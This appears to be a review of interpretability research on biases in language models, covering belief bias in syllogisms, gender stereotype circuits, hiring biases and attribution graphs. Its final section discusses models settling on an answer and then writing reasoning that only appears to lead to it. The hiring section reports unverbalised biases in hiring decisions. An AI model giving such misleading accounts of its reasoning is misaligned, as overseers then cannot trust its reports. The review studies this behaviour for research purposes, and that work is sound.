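Some later models show almost no belief bias on short syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared accuracy when logic and belief agreed with accuracy when they conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20b were at least 98% accurate even when the two conflicted. Conflict lowered accuracy by 31.6 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B and by 46.9 in Llama 3.2 3B.

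The large gaps are weaker evidence of belief bias than they look, because a model that rejects most arguments would also have one. Half of the arguments use nonsense words, which the researchers label as unbelievable, so most of the "conflict" cases are valid arguments and most of the "agreement" cases are invalid ones. By the counts in the study, a model that rejected every argument would have a gap of 52 points without any belief bias. Llama 3.2 3B rejected 84% of valid arguments, and this alone would produce about 43 of its 47 points. Gemma 3 27B accepts too many arguments, which alone would give a gap of about −25. Its actual gap is −13.7, so its answers still lean towards believable conclusions even though the gap is negative.

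Good results on syllogisms don't rule out related problems. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence conflicts with it. In 95.4% of cases, GPT-5-mini recognised that the evidence weakened the conclusion, but it judged the conclusion itself correctly in only 20.3%.

### A circuit for completing syllogisms

The most detailed internal evidence comes from a much weaker model. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. They gave it arguments to complete rather than judge, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and measured the logit of C minus the logit of B. B is the middle term, which links the premises. The terms are random capital letters, so no conclusion is more believable than another.

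Their main contrast prompt replaces the second B with a new letter, giving "All A are B. All D are C." The premises no longer connect, and B becomes the right continuation. They then used activation patching to restore activations from the intact prompt. A component scores highly only if it responds to the match between the two Bs. Another contrast replaces all the letters in the premises, which helps find the heads that carry particular letters to the end of the prompt.

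The resulting circuit has four parts:

1. Several heads in layers 9 to 12 continue "A are" with B, repeating the first premise. This pushes the model towards the wrong answer.
2. Heads in layers 5 to 7 register, at the second B, that this letter has appeared before.
3. Head 10 in layer 11 reads from the second B and writes a signal against B at the position of C.
4. Later heads carry C and the signal against B to the end of the prompt, where the model's preference changes from B to C.

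Kim and colleagues checked the third part by reading the head's weights, and found that attending to any of the 26 letters lowers that letter's logit. They describe the whole process as error correction, and note that a human expert would instead apply a rule of inference.

In these prompts, however, the premises are logically linked exactly when they repeat a letter, so the contrast can't distinguish a head that tracks the link from one that discourages any repeated letter. A circuit that discouraged repeated letters might also favour C after "All A are B. All C are B", where "all A are C" doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so their results don't show whether the circuit responds to validity.

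To test whether the circuit was necessary, they replaced the outputs of its heads with averages, and the preference for C fell. To test whether it was sufficient, they did the same to all the other heads, and the circuit alone restored the full preference. Both results held when numbers replaced the letters, and when "Each … is" replaced "All … are". Because they replaced the outputs of attention heads only, the tests don't show what the MLP blocks contribute.

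They then tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without extra assumptions. The table shows seven of these forms. Accuracy is how often the model preferred C to B.

| Form | Accuracy | Circuit necessary | Circuit sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some B are A. All B are C. So some A are C. | 84% | yes | yes |
| All B are A. Some B are C. So some A are C. | 68% | yes | yes |
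| All B are A. Some C are B. So some A are C. | 68% | yes | yes |
| All A are B. All B are C. So all A are C. | 67% | yes | yes |
| All A are B. No B are C. So no A are C. | 59% | yes | no |
| Some A are B. All B are C. So some A are C. | 43% | yes | yes |
| No A are B. All C are B. So no A are C. | 4% | no | no |

Kim and colleagues limit their claim to forms on which the model is at least 60% accurate. Only four of the 15 qualify, and none contains a negation. The threshold is also low, since guessing between two letters would give 50%. A circuit can be sufficient for a preference that is usually wrong, as on the form with 43% accuracy, because sufficiency measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, correct or not.

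### What changes when the letters become words

To bring in world knowledge, Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words. Some of the new syllogisms had true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." Others had a false premise, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." The circuit was necessary for both kinds but sufficient only when the premises were true. With a false premise, it could not restore the model's normal preference.

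The researchers also changed only the subject, "pilots", which has no bearing on whether "blond" or "people" completes the argument. With letters, this change had no effect on the logit difference on average, but with words it lowered the difference by 0.66. They report this as a 300% change, which is so large mainly because the starting value was only about 0.22. They conclude that additional attention heads carry world knowledge into the circuit and contaminate it.

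The result is good evidence that the meaning of the subject matters. It is weaker evidence for separate heads, because the drop is a total effect on the output, and knowledge about pilots could also enter through MLP blocks or the circuit's own heads. The metric also penalizes a model for preferring "people" to "blond", which is not a logical mistake, because "All pilots are people" restates the first premise and so is both true and valid.

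Results from other models suggest that using words instead of letters can matter more than whether the premises are true. Pythia 410M was 99% accurate with letters, 40% with true premises and 51% with false ones. Belief bias predicts higher accuracy with true premises than with false ones. Llama 3.2 1B fits that pattern better, with 100% accuracy on letters, 81% on true premises and 70% on false ones. Both models have a similar suppression mechanism.

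### Directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied larger models and asked them directly whether arguments were valid. Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 combinations of premises, with conclusions that are either true in the real world ("plausible") or false. They measure the content effect as

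CE = ½[(A_valid, plausible − A_valid, implausible) + (A_invalid, implausible − A_invalid, plausible)],

where A is accuracy on each group. It is 0 if plausibility has no effect and 1 if plausibility determines every answer. Unlike the gap that Poddar and colleagues used, it isn't affected by a general habit of accepting or rejecting arguments, because each difference compares arguments with the same correct answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5 32B:

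| Argument | One-word answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.095 |

All ten models in the study, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had a positive content effect when they answered in one word. The effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418.

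To find how the models represent validity, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token before the answer. In each layer, they subtracted the average activation when the model answered "invalid" from the average when it answered "valid", which gave a vector pointing towards "valid". They obtained a plausibility vector the same way, after asking the models whether the conclusions alone were true or false.

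In late layers, adding or subtracting either vector could reverse nearly all of the model's answers on the corresponding task. The vectors also had a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models examined most closely, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. For comparison, the similarity between validity and two control concepts, harmlessness and membership of a broader category, was between −0.17 and 0.13.

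Steering a model along the direction for one property also changed its judgements of the other. Adding the plausibility vector could turn "invalid" into "valid", and adding the validity vector could turn "false" into "true". In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this steering reversed more than three-quarters of the answers. The exception was Qwen3 4B, where it reversed about half.

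Part of the similarity between the vectors probably comes from how the researchers defined them. They grouped activations by the model's own answers, and a biased model answers "valid" more often when the conclusion is plausible. In the one-word test results for Qwen2.5 32B, about 67% of the arguments it labeled valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it labeled invalid. The validity vector would therefore partly reflect plausibility even if the model represented the two properties separately.

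Both vectors might also include a general signal for accepting a statement, since "valid" and "true" are both forms of approval. The controls don't test for this, because calling a request harmless or a category broader doesn't mean accepting a statement. A task such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical would be a better control.

Similarity predicts some of the behaviour. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect, though the size of this relationship is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.101). Writing a chain of thought made a larger difference, lowering the content effect by 0.188 at the same similarity, but it did not significantly change how similar the vectors were.

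### Steering against the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to separate validity from plausibility with a third vector, the average activation on the validity task minus the average on the plausibility task. They multiplied it by 1.5 and added it while the model judged arguments. In layer 43 of Qwen2.5 32B, this reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 but raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they no longer depended much on plausibility.

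The researchers take the reduction as further evidence that entangled representations cause the bias, but the reduction may have a simpler cause. The validity prompts contain premises and ask about logic, while the plausibility prompts contain a single statement and ask about facts. The vector includes these differences, so it may work like a stronger instruction to judge the logic, without separating the two directions.

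In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) based their steering vectors on the difference between activations that led to correct and incorrect validity judgements. They added a multiple of the vector at the last token of the prompt, about three-quarters of the way through the network. Their content-effect score is in percentage points, and lower is better.

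| Model and method | Accuracy, before → after | Content effect, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fixed steering | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed steering | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed steering | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed steering | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, conditional steering | 77.8% → 92.6% | 17.5 → 4.0 |
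| Qwen2.5 3B, conditional steering | 85.3% → 85.3% | 7.1 → 5.2 |

In Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B, subtracting the vector gave the best results, even though this moves activations away from those that led to correct answers. Valentino and colleagues found that one sign generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and the other on invalid ones, so the vector seems to control how readily the model answers "valid". Half of their content-effect score is the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. Correcting a general habit of answering "valid" would therefore lower the score even if plausibility mattered as much as before.

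Fixed steering did not help the two 3B models without examples in the prompt, so the researchers also let the steering direction depend on the argument. Their method compares the model's activation with stored activations from training arguments, takes a vote among the most similar ones to judge whether the argument is valid, and steers towards that verdict. The stored arguments carry correct labels, so the vote is a separate classifier for validity. Its success in Llama 3.2 3B suggests that the activations contain information about validity that the model doesn't fully use when it answers, although the classifier might only be recognising familiar argument forms.

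The benefits transferred unevenly. On ProntoQA, which tests deduction from several premises, steering raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 62.2% to 52.2%.

### A disturbed mechanism or a single one

These results could mean that the models have a sound mechanism for logic that a separate bias disturbs, or that they have a single mechanism that does not separate logic from plausibility. If the logic mechanism is sound and separate, it should distinguish valid from invalid arguments when their content is neither plausible nor implausible, and researchers should be able to disable the bias without damaging the mechanism.

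The evidence from GPT-2 Medium gives little support for a sound reasoning mechanism. The model's circuit works without world knowledge, but it fails on most valid argument forms and may only discourage repetition. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) argues more generally against inferring logic from valid completions, because the model is only continuing text plausibly and the same circuits produce valid and invalid conclusions. For example, after "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," a model that has only been pretrained may well continue with "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow.

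A plausibility vector can change a judgement of validity, which seems to favour a single mechanism. But two separate computations could also write to the same direction when they reach the final decision. This is most likely in late layers, the only ones where steering worked. Chain of thought reduces the content effect even though the vectors stay about as similar, which also counts against a simple version of the single-mechanism reading.

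The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from a different task. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested inferences about order, such as which of two US states has more people. Some prompts gave an order that contradicted the facts. Accuracy was higher with the true order than with the reversed one in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. When the models reasoned in writing, accuracy on reversed orders improved in 98 of the 110.

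They then erased the direction in Qwen3 32B that encodes the familiar order. This made the model worse at answering from memory but did not impair the answers it gave after written reasoning. When they instead disabled 32 heads that read the relations in the prompt, accuracy after reasoning fell, while answers from memory hardly changed. In small transformers trained for the task, erasing the direction also removed the bias towards the familiar order.

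This double result is hard to explain with a single mechanism, at least for order and for models that reason in writing. The result may not apply to one-word judgements of syllogisms, where the model has no written steps to read back. Written reasoning doesn't always remove the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues found a content effect in Qwen3 32B of 0.063 without a chain of thought and 0.064 with one.

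For the larger models, the evidence best fits an account in which information about validity and plausibility comes from partly separate sources and meets in a shared late representation. The logical part still can't be called sound when models answer directly, because Qwen2.5 32B got about 18% of arguments wrong even after steering removed most of the effect of plausibility. A more direct test would patch activations between arguments that share a conclusion but differ in validity, and between arguments that share a form but differ in plausibility. If different early components mattered in the two cases, the single-mechanism explanation would be hard to defend.

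Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models confuse believability with validity because valid arguments in their training data usually have true premises. They have not tested this, but Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on syllogisms generated from rules, without that correlation. They describe it in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, their entry in a competition on separating logic from content. The model reached 100% accuracy with no measured content bias in English. On the hardest task, which added distracting premises in several languages, accuracy was 89% and some bias remained.

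## Gender stereotypes and gender facts in the same circuits

A model that continues "The mother is nice, isn't" with "she" is using the meaning of "mother". The word "nurse" doesn't specify gender, so a model that continues "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" is relying on a stereotype. If different components produce the two answers, researchers could disable the ones behind the stereotype and keep the fact, but disabling shared components would damage both.

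The search for such components goes back to 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis, a form of activation patching, to gender bias in GPT-2. They traced the bias to a small set of attention heads and neurons (the individual units inside MLP blocks), as Chandna, Bashir and Sen recount in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025). But finding neurons that contribute to the stereotype that nurses are women doesn't show whether the model also needs them to represent the fact that mothers are women.

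### Separate questions for facts and stereotypes

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) uses a set of prompts to test both gender stereotypes and gender facts. Each prompt gives one kind of clue to a person's gender and asks for another. The five kinds are pronouns, explicit gender words such as "female", first names, nouns that are gendered by definition, and words with only a stereotypical gender, such as "nurse" or "nurturing". Pairing each kind with each of the others gives 20 subsets. The circuit analysis focuses on eight of them because the models gave the expected answer a probability well under 1% in the rest.

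| Clue | Answer is a pronoun | Answer is a gender word |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | (same kind) | She identifies as [female] |
| Gender word | The woman is nice, isn't [she] | (same kind) |
| Name | Mary is nice, isn't [she] | Mary identifies as [female] |
| Noun with a gender in its definition | The sister is nice, isn't [she] | The sister identifies as [female] |
| Stereotype | The nurse is nice, isn't [she] | The nurse identifies as [female] |

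The stereotype prompts don't always produce a stereotyped answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave "he" an average probability of 55% after stereotypically masculine subjects, but "she" only 15% after stereotypically feminine ones. Veloso and Schütze kept all the prompts, including those where the model preferred another answer.

### Circuits that work on each other's questions

For each subset, Veloso and Schütze made contrast pairs by switching the subject's gender, then scored the edges of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B with EAP-IG. They added edges in steps of 10,000, under 1% of the total, until the circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

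The circuits for facts and stereotypes shared many edges and, more importantly, could replace each other. When the researchers kept only the circuit for "The nurse identifies as" in Llama and tested it on "She identifies as", its faithfulness was 1.0, so it recovered all of the model's performance on a purely factual question. Circuits for nouns like "sister" also worked well on stereotypes. On average, circuits for gender words had a faithfulness of 0.77 on questions answered with a gender word and 0.73 on questions answered with a pronoun. Circuits for names transferred worst.

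This overlap is a serious problem for anyone who wants to delete a "bias circuit". The edges that attribution identifies for "nurse" are also largely sufficient for the factual answers, so deleting them would probably remove much of what the model needs for "mother".

The overlap may still exaggerate how similar the two computations are. Every pronoun circuit must end by raising "she" above "he" or the reverse, and edges that do only this will appear in all of them. Chen and colleagues' label-swapped prompts controlled for a similar problem with answer letters. An overlap figure for whole circuits can't show whether the earlier edges, which turn "nurse" or "sister" into a gender signal, are also shared.

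The contrast pairs add to the problem. A prompt about a nurse is paired with one that contains "male" or another explicitly masculine word, so the two differ in a gender fact as well as a stereotype. Edges that carry the fact can score highly even if the model doesn't use them to process "nurse". A pair that contrasts a nurse with a plumber would contain only stereotypes.

An edge can also play different roles at different words. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that the usual methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions, so an edge that matters at "nurse" and one that matters at the last word can count as the same edge. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, preventing this cancellation changed 17% of the top-ranked 1% of edges, while using a different sample of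 the data changed 4%.

Haklay and colleagues also studied a case in which following the stereotype is clearly an error. In "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many", "she" must be the doctor. The team selected prompts on which Llama 3 8B chose the stereotypical person instead, and scored edges separately for each part of the sentence. The resulting circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits. Nobody has yet compared circuits of this kind for gender facts and gender stereotypes.

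### Disabling the neurons behind a stereotype

Veloso and Schütze measured the damage to factual knowledge directly. They used integrated gradients to find the 50 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender words after stereotypical subjects, then disabled them by setting each to zero or to its average value. The table shows how often the models ranked the expected answer above the opposite-gender answer and above a neutral word.

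| Model and treatment of the 50 neurons | Stereotype prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 78.8% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, set to zero | 52.5% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, set to average | 68.8% | 98.9% |
| OLMo 7B, unchanged | 77.5% | 98.9% |
| OLMo 7B, set to average | 61.3% | 73.1% |

In OLMo, the edit harmed the facts more than the stereotypes. In Llama, it was barely selective when measured by the gap between the probabilities of the masculine and feminine answers, which doesn't depend on which answer wins. When the researchers set the neurons to zero, that gap fell by 66% on stereotype prompts and 59% on factual ones. Llama's factual answers fell by much less than its stereotypical ones, but factual answers start with a much larger lead, so the same loss of signal changes fewer of them.

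Llama's stereotypical answers lost probability mostly to neutral words like "they" and "person", whose share rose from 3% to 29%, while the share of opposite-gender words fell slightly. This suggests that the neurons promote gendered words in general. One neuron in layer 31 of OLMo fits this description. Its output vector lowers the logits of "she", "her" and "woman", and it ranks highly for pronouns that follow gender words, names, family nouns and stereotypes.

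Disabling 50 random neurons in Llama had practically no effect, so the damage is specific to the neurons that attribution selected. Veloso and Schütze also disabled the 50 strongest neurons that ranked highly for stereotypes but not for the factual subsets, and none of Llama's preferences changed. This is evidence against stereotypes being stored separately in single neurons, but it is somewhat weak because excluding every shared neuron leaves only those with lower scores, which would probably have had small effects anyway.

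On a benchmark that tests only stereotypes, lower confidence in "she" after "nurse" counts as an improvement, even if the model has also become less confident in "she" after "mother" or worse at grammar. After the researchers disabled just five neurons in OLMo, the number of pronouns among its ten most likely next words on the stereotype prompts fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

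### Different edges for similar sentences

Two studies have used EAP to test whether social biases are located in fixed parts of the network. Chandna, Bashir and Sen prompted GPT-2 and Llama 2 with openings such as "Afghan people are so" and "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", then measured the probability of positive words for nationalities and male words for professions. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, used prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", covering 165 identities, and compared them with versions that used "They". Models tended to produce more positive continuations after "we" than after "they", including in 30-token passages.

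Both groups found that high-scoring edges cluster in certain layers, but the layers differ, even in the same models.

| Model | Nationality and gender | "Us versus them" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | 2–6 | peak at 8–9 |
| GPT-2 Large, 36 layers | 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 | peak near 25 |
| Llama 2, 32 layers | 0–11 and 30–31 | 16–23 |
| Llama 3 8B, 32 layers | not tested | 14–23 and 28–31 |

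The biases, word lists and metrics also differ, so both results could be right. If both are, these models have no single location shared by all social biases. Chandna and colleagues likewise found almost no overlap between the edges for nationality bias and those for gender bias, but their nationality metric counts positive words and their gender metric counts male words, and this difference alone could explain the lack of overlap.

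Small changes in wording affected the top edges more than expected. Adding "As expected," before "Afghan people are so" hardly changes the meaning, but the two prompts had few top edges in common. For gender, the top edges stayed largely the same even when the prompt changed from a doctor who made a mistake to one who performed a miracle.

Chandna and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on Shakespeare noticeably changed the edges but left the nationality bias unchanged. Prama and colleagues repeated this with the 300 top-scoring edges. GPT-2 Small kept about 90% of them after the Shakespeare training, but Llama 2 kept only 2% of its edges for "we". Training Llama 3 to reduce the bias replaced all 300 edges for "we" but preserved 84% of the edges from "we" and "they" prompts combined. This odd combination may mean that many edges have similar scores and change rank easily. Circuits can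 also be unstable on standard benchmark tasks unrelated to bias, so the instability is weak evidence about how models store bias.

The small circuits don't account for much of the behaviour. With only the 30 top-scoring edges intact, the bias score differed from the full model's by 61% to 86%, on the metric and contrast prompts that Prama and colleagues preferred. They report that removing the top 5% of edges in GPT-2 Small cuts the attribution score by at least 90%, but when they patched 5% of edges and measured the bias itself, it fell by 5.7%. The 90% figure mostly shows that a few edges hold most of the estimated effect, and that estimate may be wrong.

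### Random edges do as much damage

To test whether the edges matter specifically for bias, Prama and colleagues patched the top 1% and, for comparison, an equal number chosen at random from highly active edges. They then tested how well the models judged whether sentences were grammatical and chose sensible continuations. Each cell shows the decrease for the selected edges, then for the random ones.

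| Model | Bias score | Grammar judgements | Sensible continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% / 1.6% | 9.3% / 13.0% | 7.0% / 5.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% / 5.7% | 12.3% / 15.8% | 23.7% / 29.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.4% / 6.3% | 18.2% / 16.4% | 64.2% / 65.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.6% / 9.9% | 20.7% / 19.0% | 54.0% / 50.4% |

Patching the selected edges changed the bias score two to four times as much as patching random ones, so attribution did identify edges relevant to bias. Prama and colleagues also conclude that the bias pathways are entangled with general language ability. Their control doesn't support this, because patching random edges damaged language ability about as much. The damage seems to come from patching so many active edges at once, whatever those edges normally do.

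After patching, the models could barely predict text, so their lower bias scores mean little. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and guessing uniformly over Llama 3's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 128,256. Patching raised Llama 3's perplexity by about 101,000 with the selected edges and 303,000 with random ones.

Chandna and colleagues did less damage with a similar intervention, but their results vary a lot. Corrupting 400 edges in GPT-2 Small reduced nationality bias by 36%, but also lowered scores for grammar by 23% and for recognising names of people and places by 20%. In Llama 2, with the "As expected" wording, corrupting 3,000 edges reduced the bias by 35% and changed the other two scores by only 0.01%. In GPT-2 Large, the bias increased by 9% with the plain wording and fell by 71% with "As expected". These figures don't fit a general rule that bias and language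 ability are always separable or always inseparable.

Neither study tested gender facts or facts about the groups it covered. A model could lose the fact that a mother is female without any change in its grammar scores, so the two studies can't confirm or contradict the entanglement that Veloso and Schütze found.

### Whether written reasoning removes the bias

Asking the model to reason first might be a safer remedy than editing components, which is a blunt method. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested this on four sets of ambiguous gender questions. Each question offered a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and "cannot be determined", which was always correct. The table shows how often five models chose the correct answer without and with the instruction to think step by step.

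| Model | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43% → 76% | 22% → 31% | 32% → 40% | 46% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% → 95% | 65% → 79% | 60% → 60% | 69% → 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% → 97% | 95% → 93% | 82% → 75% | 71% → 74% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% → 100% | 97% → 93% | 78% → 69% | 92% → 90% |
| QwQ 32B | 97% → 99% | 85% → 68% | 64% → 64% | 78% → 77% |

Reasoning helped the two models that did worst without it, but often made the Qwen models worse. On StereoSet, QwQ abstained equally often with and without reasoning, but its preference for stereotypical over anti-stereotypical answers rose from 0.35 without reasoning to 0.70 with it, on a scale from −1 to 1.

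Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the tests. The models' reasoning about ambiguous BBQ questions contained word-for-word text from the unambiguous versions. Openly biased statements appeared only on SocioEconomicQA, the one test set released after all five models' training cutoffs.

Pearman and colleagues compared how much attention each head in the Qwen models paid to the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words. Certain clusters of heads attended more to the stereotypical word when the model gave the stereotypical answer, more to the other word when it gave the opposite answer, and about equally to both when it abstained. Written reasoning made attention more balanced overall but didn't eliminate the imbalance in these heads. The researchers also trained probes on hidden states to predict which kind of answer the model would choose. The probes worked well in most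 layers, with and without reasoning, including layers whose heads showed no such imbalance.

They conclude from this that reasoning corrects the bias only superficially and leaves it in the model's representations. Their evidence for inconsistent behaviour is good, but the internal evidence is weaker. A head that attends to whichever option the model is about to choose would show the same pattern on chemistry questions, and Sun, Kong and colleagues found a roughly similar head in their study of persuasion. Similarly, the probes' target is the model's own answer, so they would succeed whenever the upcoming answer is readable from the hidden states, whether or not a stereotype caused it. Pearman and colleagues themselves warn that attention may not cause the answers and that leakage between training and test data could inflate the probe results.

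An intervention would distinguish these possibilities better. If reasoning only masks the bias, restoring the heads' original attention after the model has reasoned should bring back the stereotypical answer. If it doesn't, the heads may only reflect a choice made elsewhere.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

In the most successful intervention so far, Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender directions and cut gaps of up to 12% in interview rates to below 2.5%, without trying to separate stereotypes from facts. The gaps favoured Black and female applicants, as did most of those found in the automated search for unverbalised hiring biases. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the name and pronouns changed.

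Their edit needs access to the model's activations, so they used it on four open models. At each layer, they averaged the activations for two groups, such as prompts about Black and White people, and took the difference. After adjusting for the normal spread of each activation value, they scaled the result to a direction u of length 1. They then set every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

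v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

For example, if the groups average 2 and 4 along u, the edit sets every activation's value along u to 3 and leaves the components orthogonal to u unchanged. It does this at every layer and token. Setting the value to zero instead severely impaired the Gemma 3 models, perhaps because zero is far from their activations' usual values along u.

The directions came from short synthetic prompts, but the edit worked on real résumés. It also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni group at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. A college signals more than race, but directions learned from other prompts removed most of the difference between the two pairs of colleges, which suggests that the models had inferred race and used it.

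The edit lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, but by 1.1 and 3.7 for the larger and smaller Gemma 3 models. In the realistic setting, it also raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered Mistral's from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias. But if the acceptance rates of two equally large groups differ by 12 points, giving both groups the higher or the lower rate moves the average by only 6, so the edit probably also affected how strictly these models judge applicants in general.

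None of this contradicts the entanglement reported in *GKnow*. Deciding whom to interview requires no knowledge of gender, so an edit can remove gender facts along with stereotypes and still give the right result. A translation model, however, needs those facts to choose between "he" and "she" for somebody's mother. MMLU contains few questions that would reveal the loss, but running the *GKnow* prompts on the edited models would be a simple way to check for it.

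The success of the edit is good evidence that information along these directions helps cause the hiring gap, but the directions could also include anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts they separate, such as associations with particular names. Any large disturbance to a model might also reduce a bias, as random directions did in Huang, Zhang and colleagues' study of judgement biases. The small losses on MMLU make this explanation unlikely for Mistral and Gemma 2, but a comparison with random directions would be a better test.

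The edit is also of little use for finding out how race affects the decision. In the janitor's case, removing ethnicity everywhere would block both its direct effect on approval and its effect through his income, so closing the gap this way wouldn't show which effect was responsible. Editing only some layers or tokens could separate the two. For example, if removing ethnicity only from the tokens that describe his income closed most of the gap, the biased interpretation of income would be the more likely cause.

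Karvonen and Marks also used attribution patching to score learned features about a quarter of the way through each model, hoping to predict which models would become biased in realistic settings. Models with more race and gender features near the top of the ranking seemed to show more bias in those settings. But there were only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, and the method gave inconsistent results when they used it to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

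## Answers settled before the written reasoning

A model can settle on an answer first and then write a chain of thought that appears to lead to it. Each step may look ordinary, so the text alone can't show whether the answer or the reasoning came first. The circuits in the earlier cases can't show this either, because they combine scores from many contrast pairs. To check a single written step, a researcher needs a map of the computation on one prompt, such as an attribution graph.

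### Building an attribution graph

Single neurons in an MLP block often respond to many unrelated things, so a map made of neurons would be hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP blocks using features. These are units that are active on few tokens and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, the estimated MLP output at layer ℓ is

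ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ W(k→ℓ)·a(k), with k running from 1 to ℓ.

Training reduces the squared error of this estimate and penalises active features, so roughly a hundred are active at each token. Researchers then label a feature by reading text that activates it.

The features are not accurate enough to replace the MLP blocks. When 10 million features replaced all the MLP blocks in a small 18-layer model, the top prediction matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest tokens.

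For a particular prompt, they therefore build a corrected copy of the model. At each layer and token, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the features' estimate. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers the model divides by to rescale its activations) at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features explain the output. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of such methods, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the match includes all the computation in the error terms.

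Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s)·w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) adds up all the direct paths between the two. The edges into a feature sum to its total input, so the graph divides that input exactly among its sources.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune those with little influence on the output, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand and give each group a label, such as "say a capital".

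### What the graph leaves out

Freezing attention hides why the model moved information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The attribution graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step happened in attention. Attribution graphs of many biases would have the same gap. In the persuasion study by Sun, Kong and colleagues, changing only where one head attended restored many correct answers, but an attribution graph would have treated that head's attention as fixed.

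Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so a path traced back to one ends there. Before pruning, an average of 39% of the prompt's influence on the output ran through error terms in the 18-layer model. When the researchers gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and they couldn't trace why the model refused.

A transcoder can also produce the right MLP outputs through different steps from the model's own. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these repeated steps. Its paths average 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, which makes the graph easier to read but can hide a chain that the model uses. This is a serious limitation when trying to determine which step came first.

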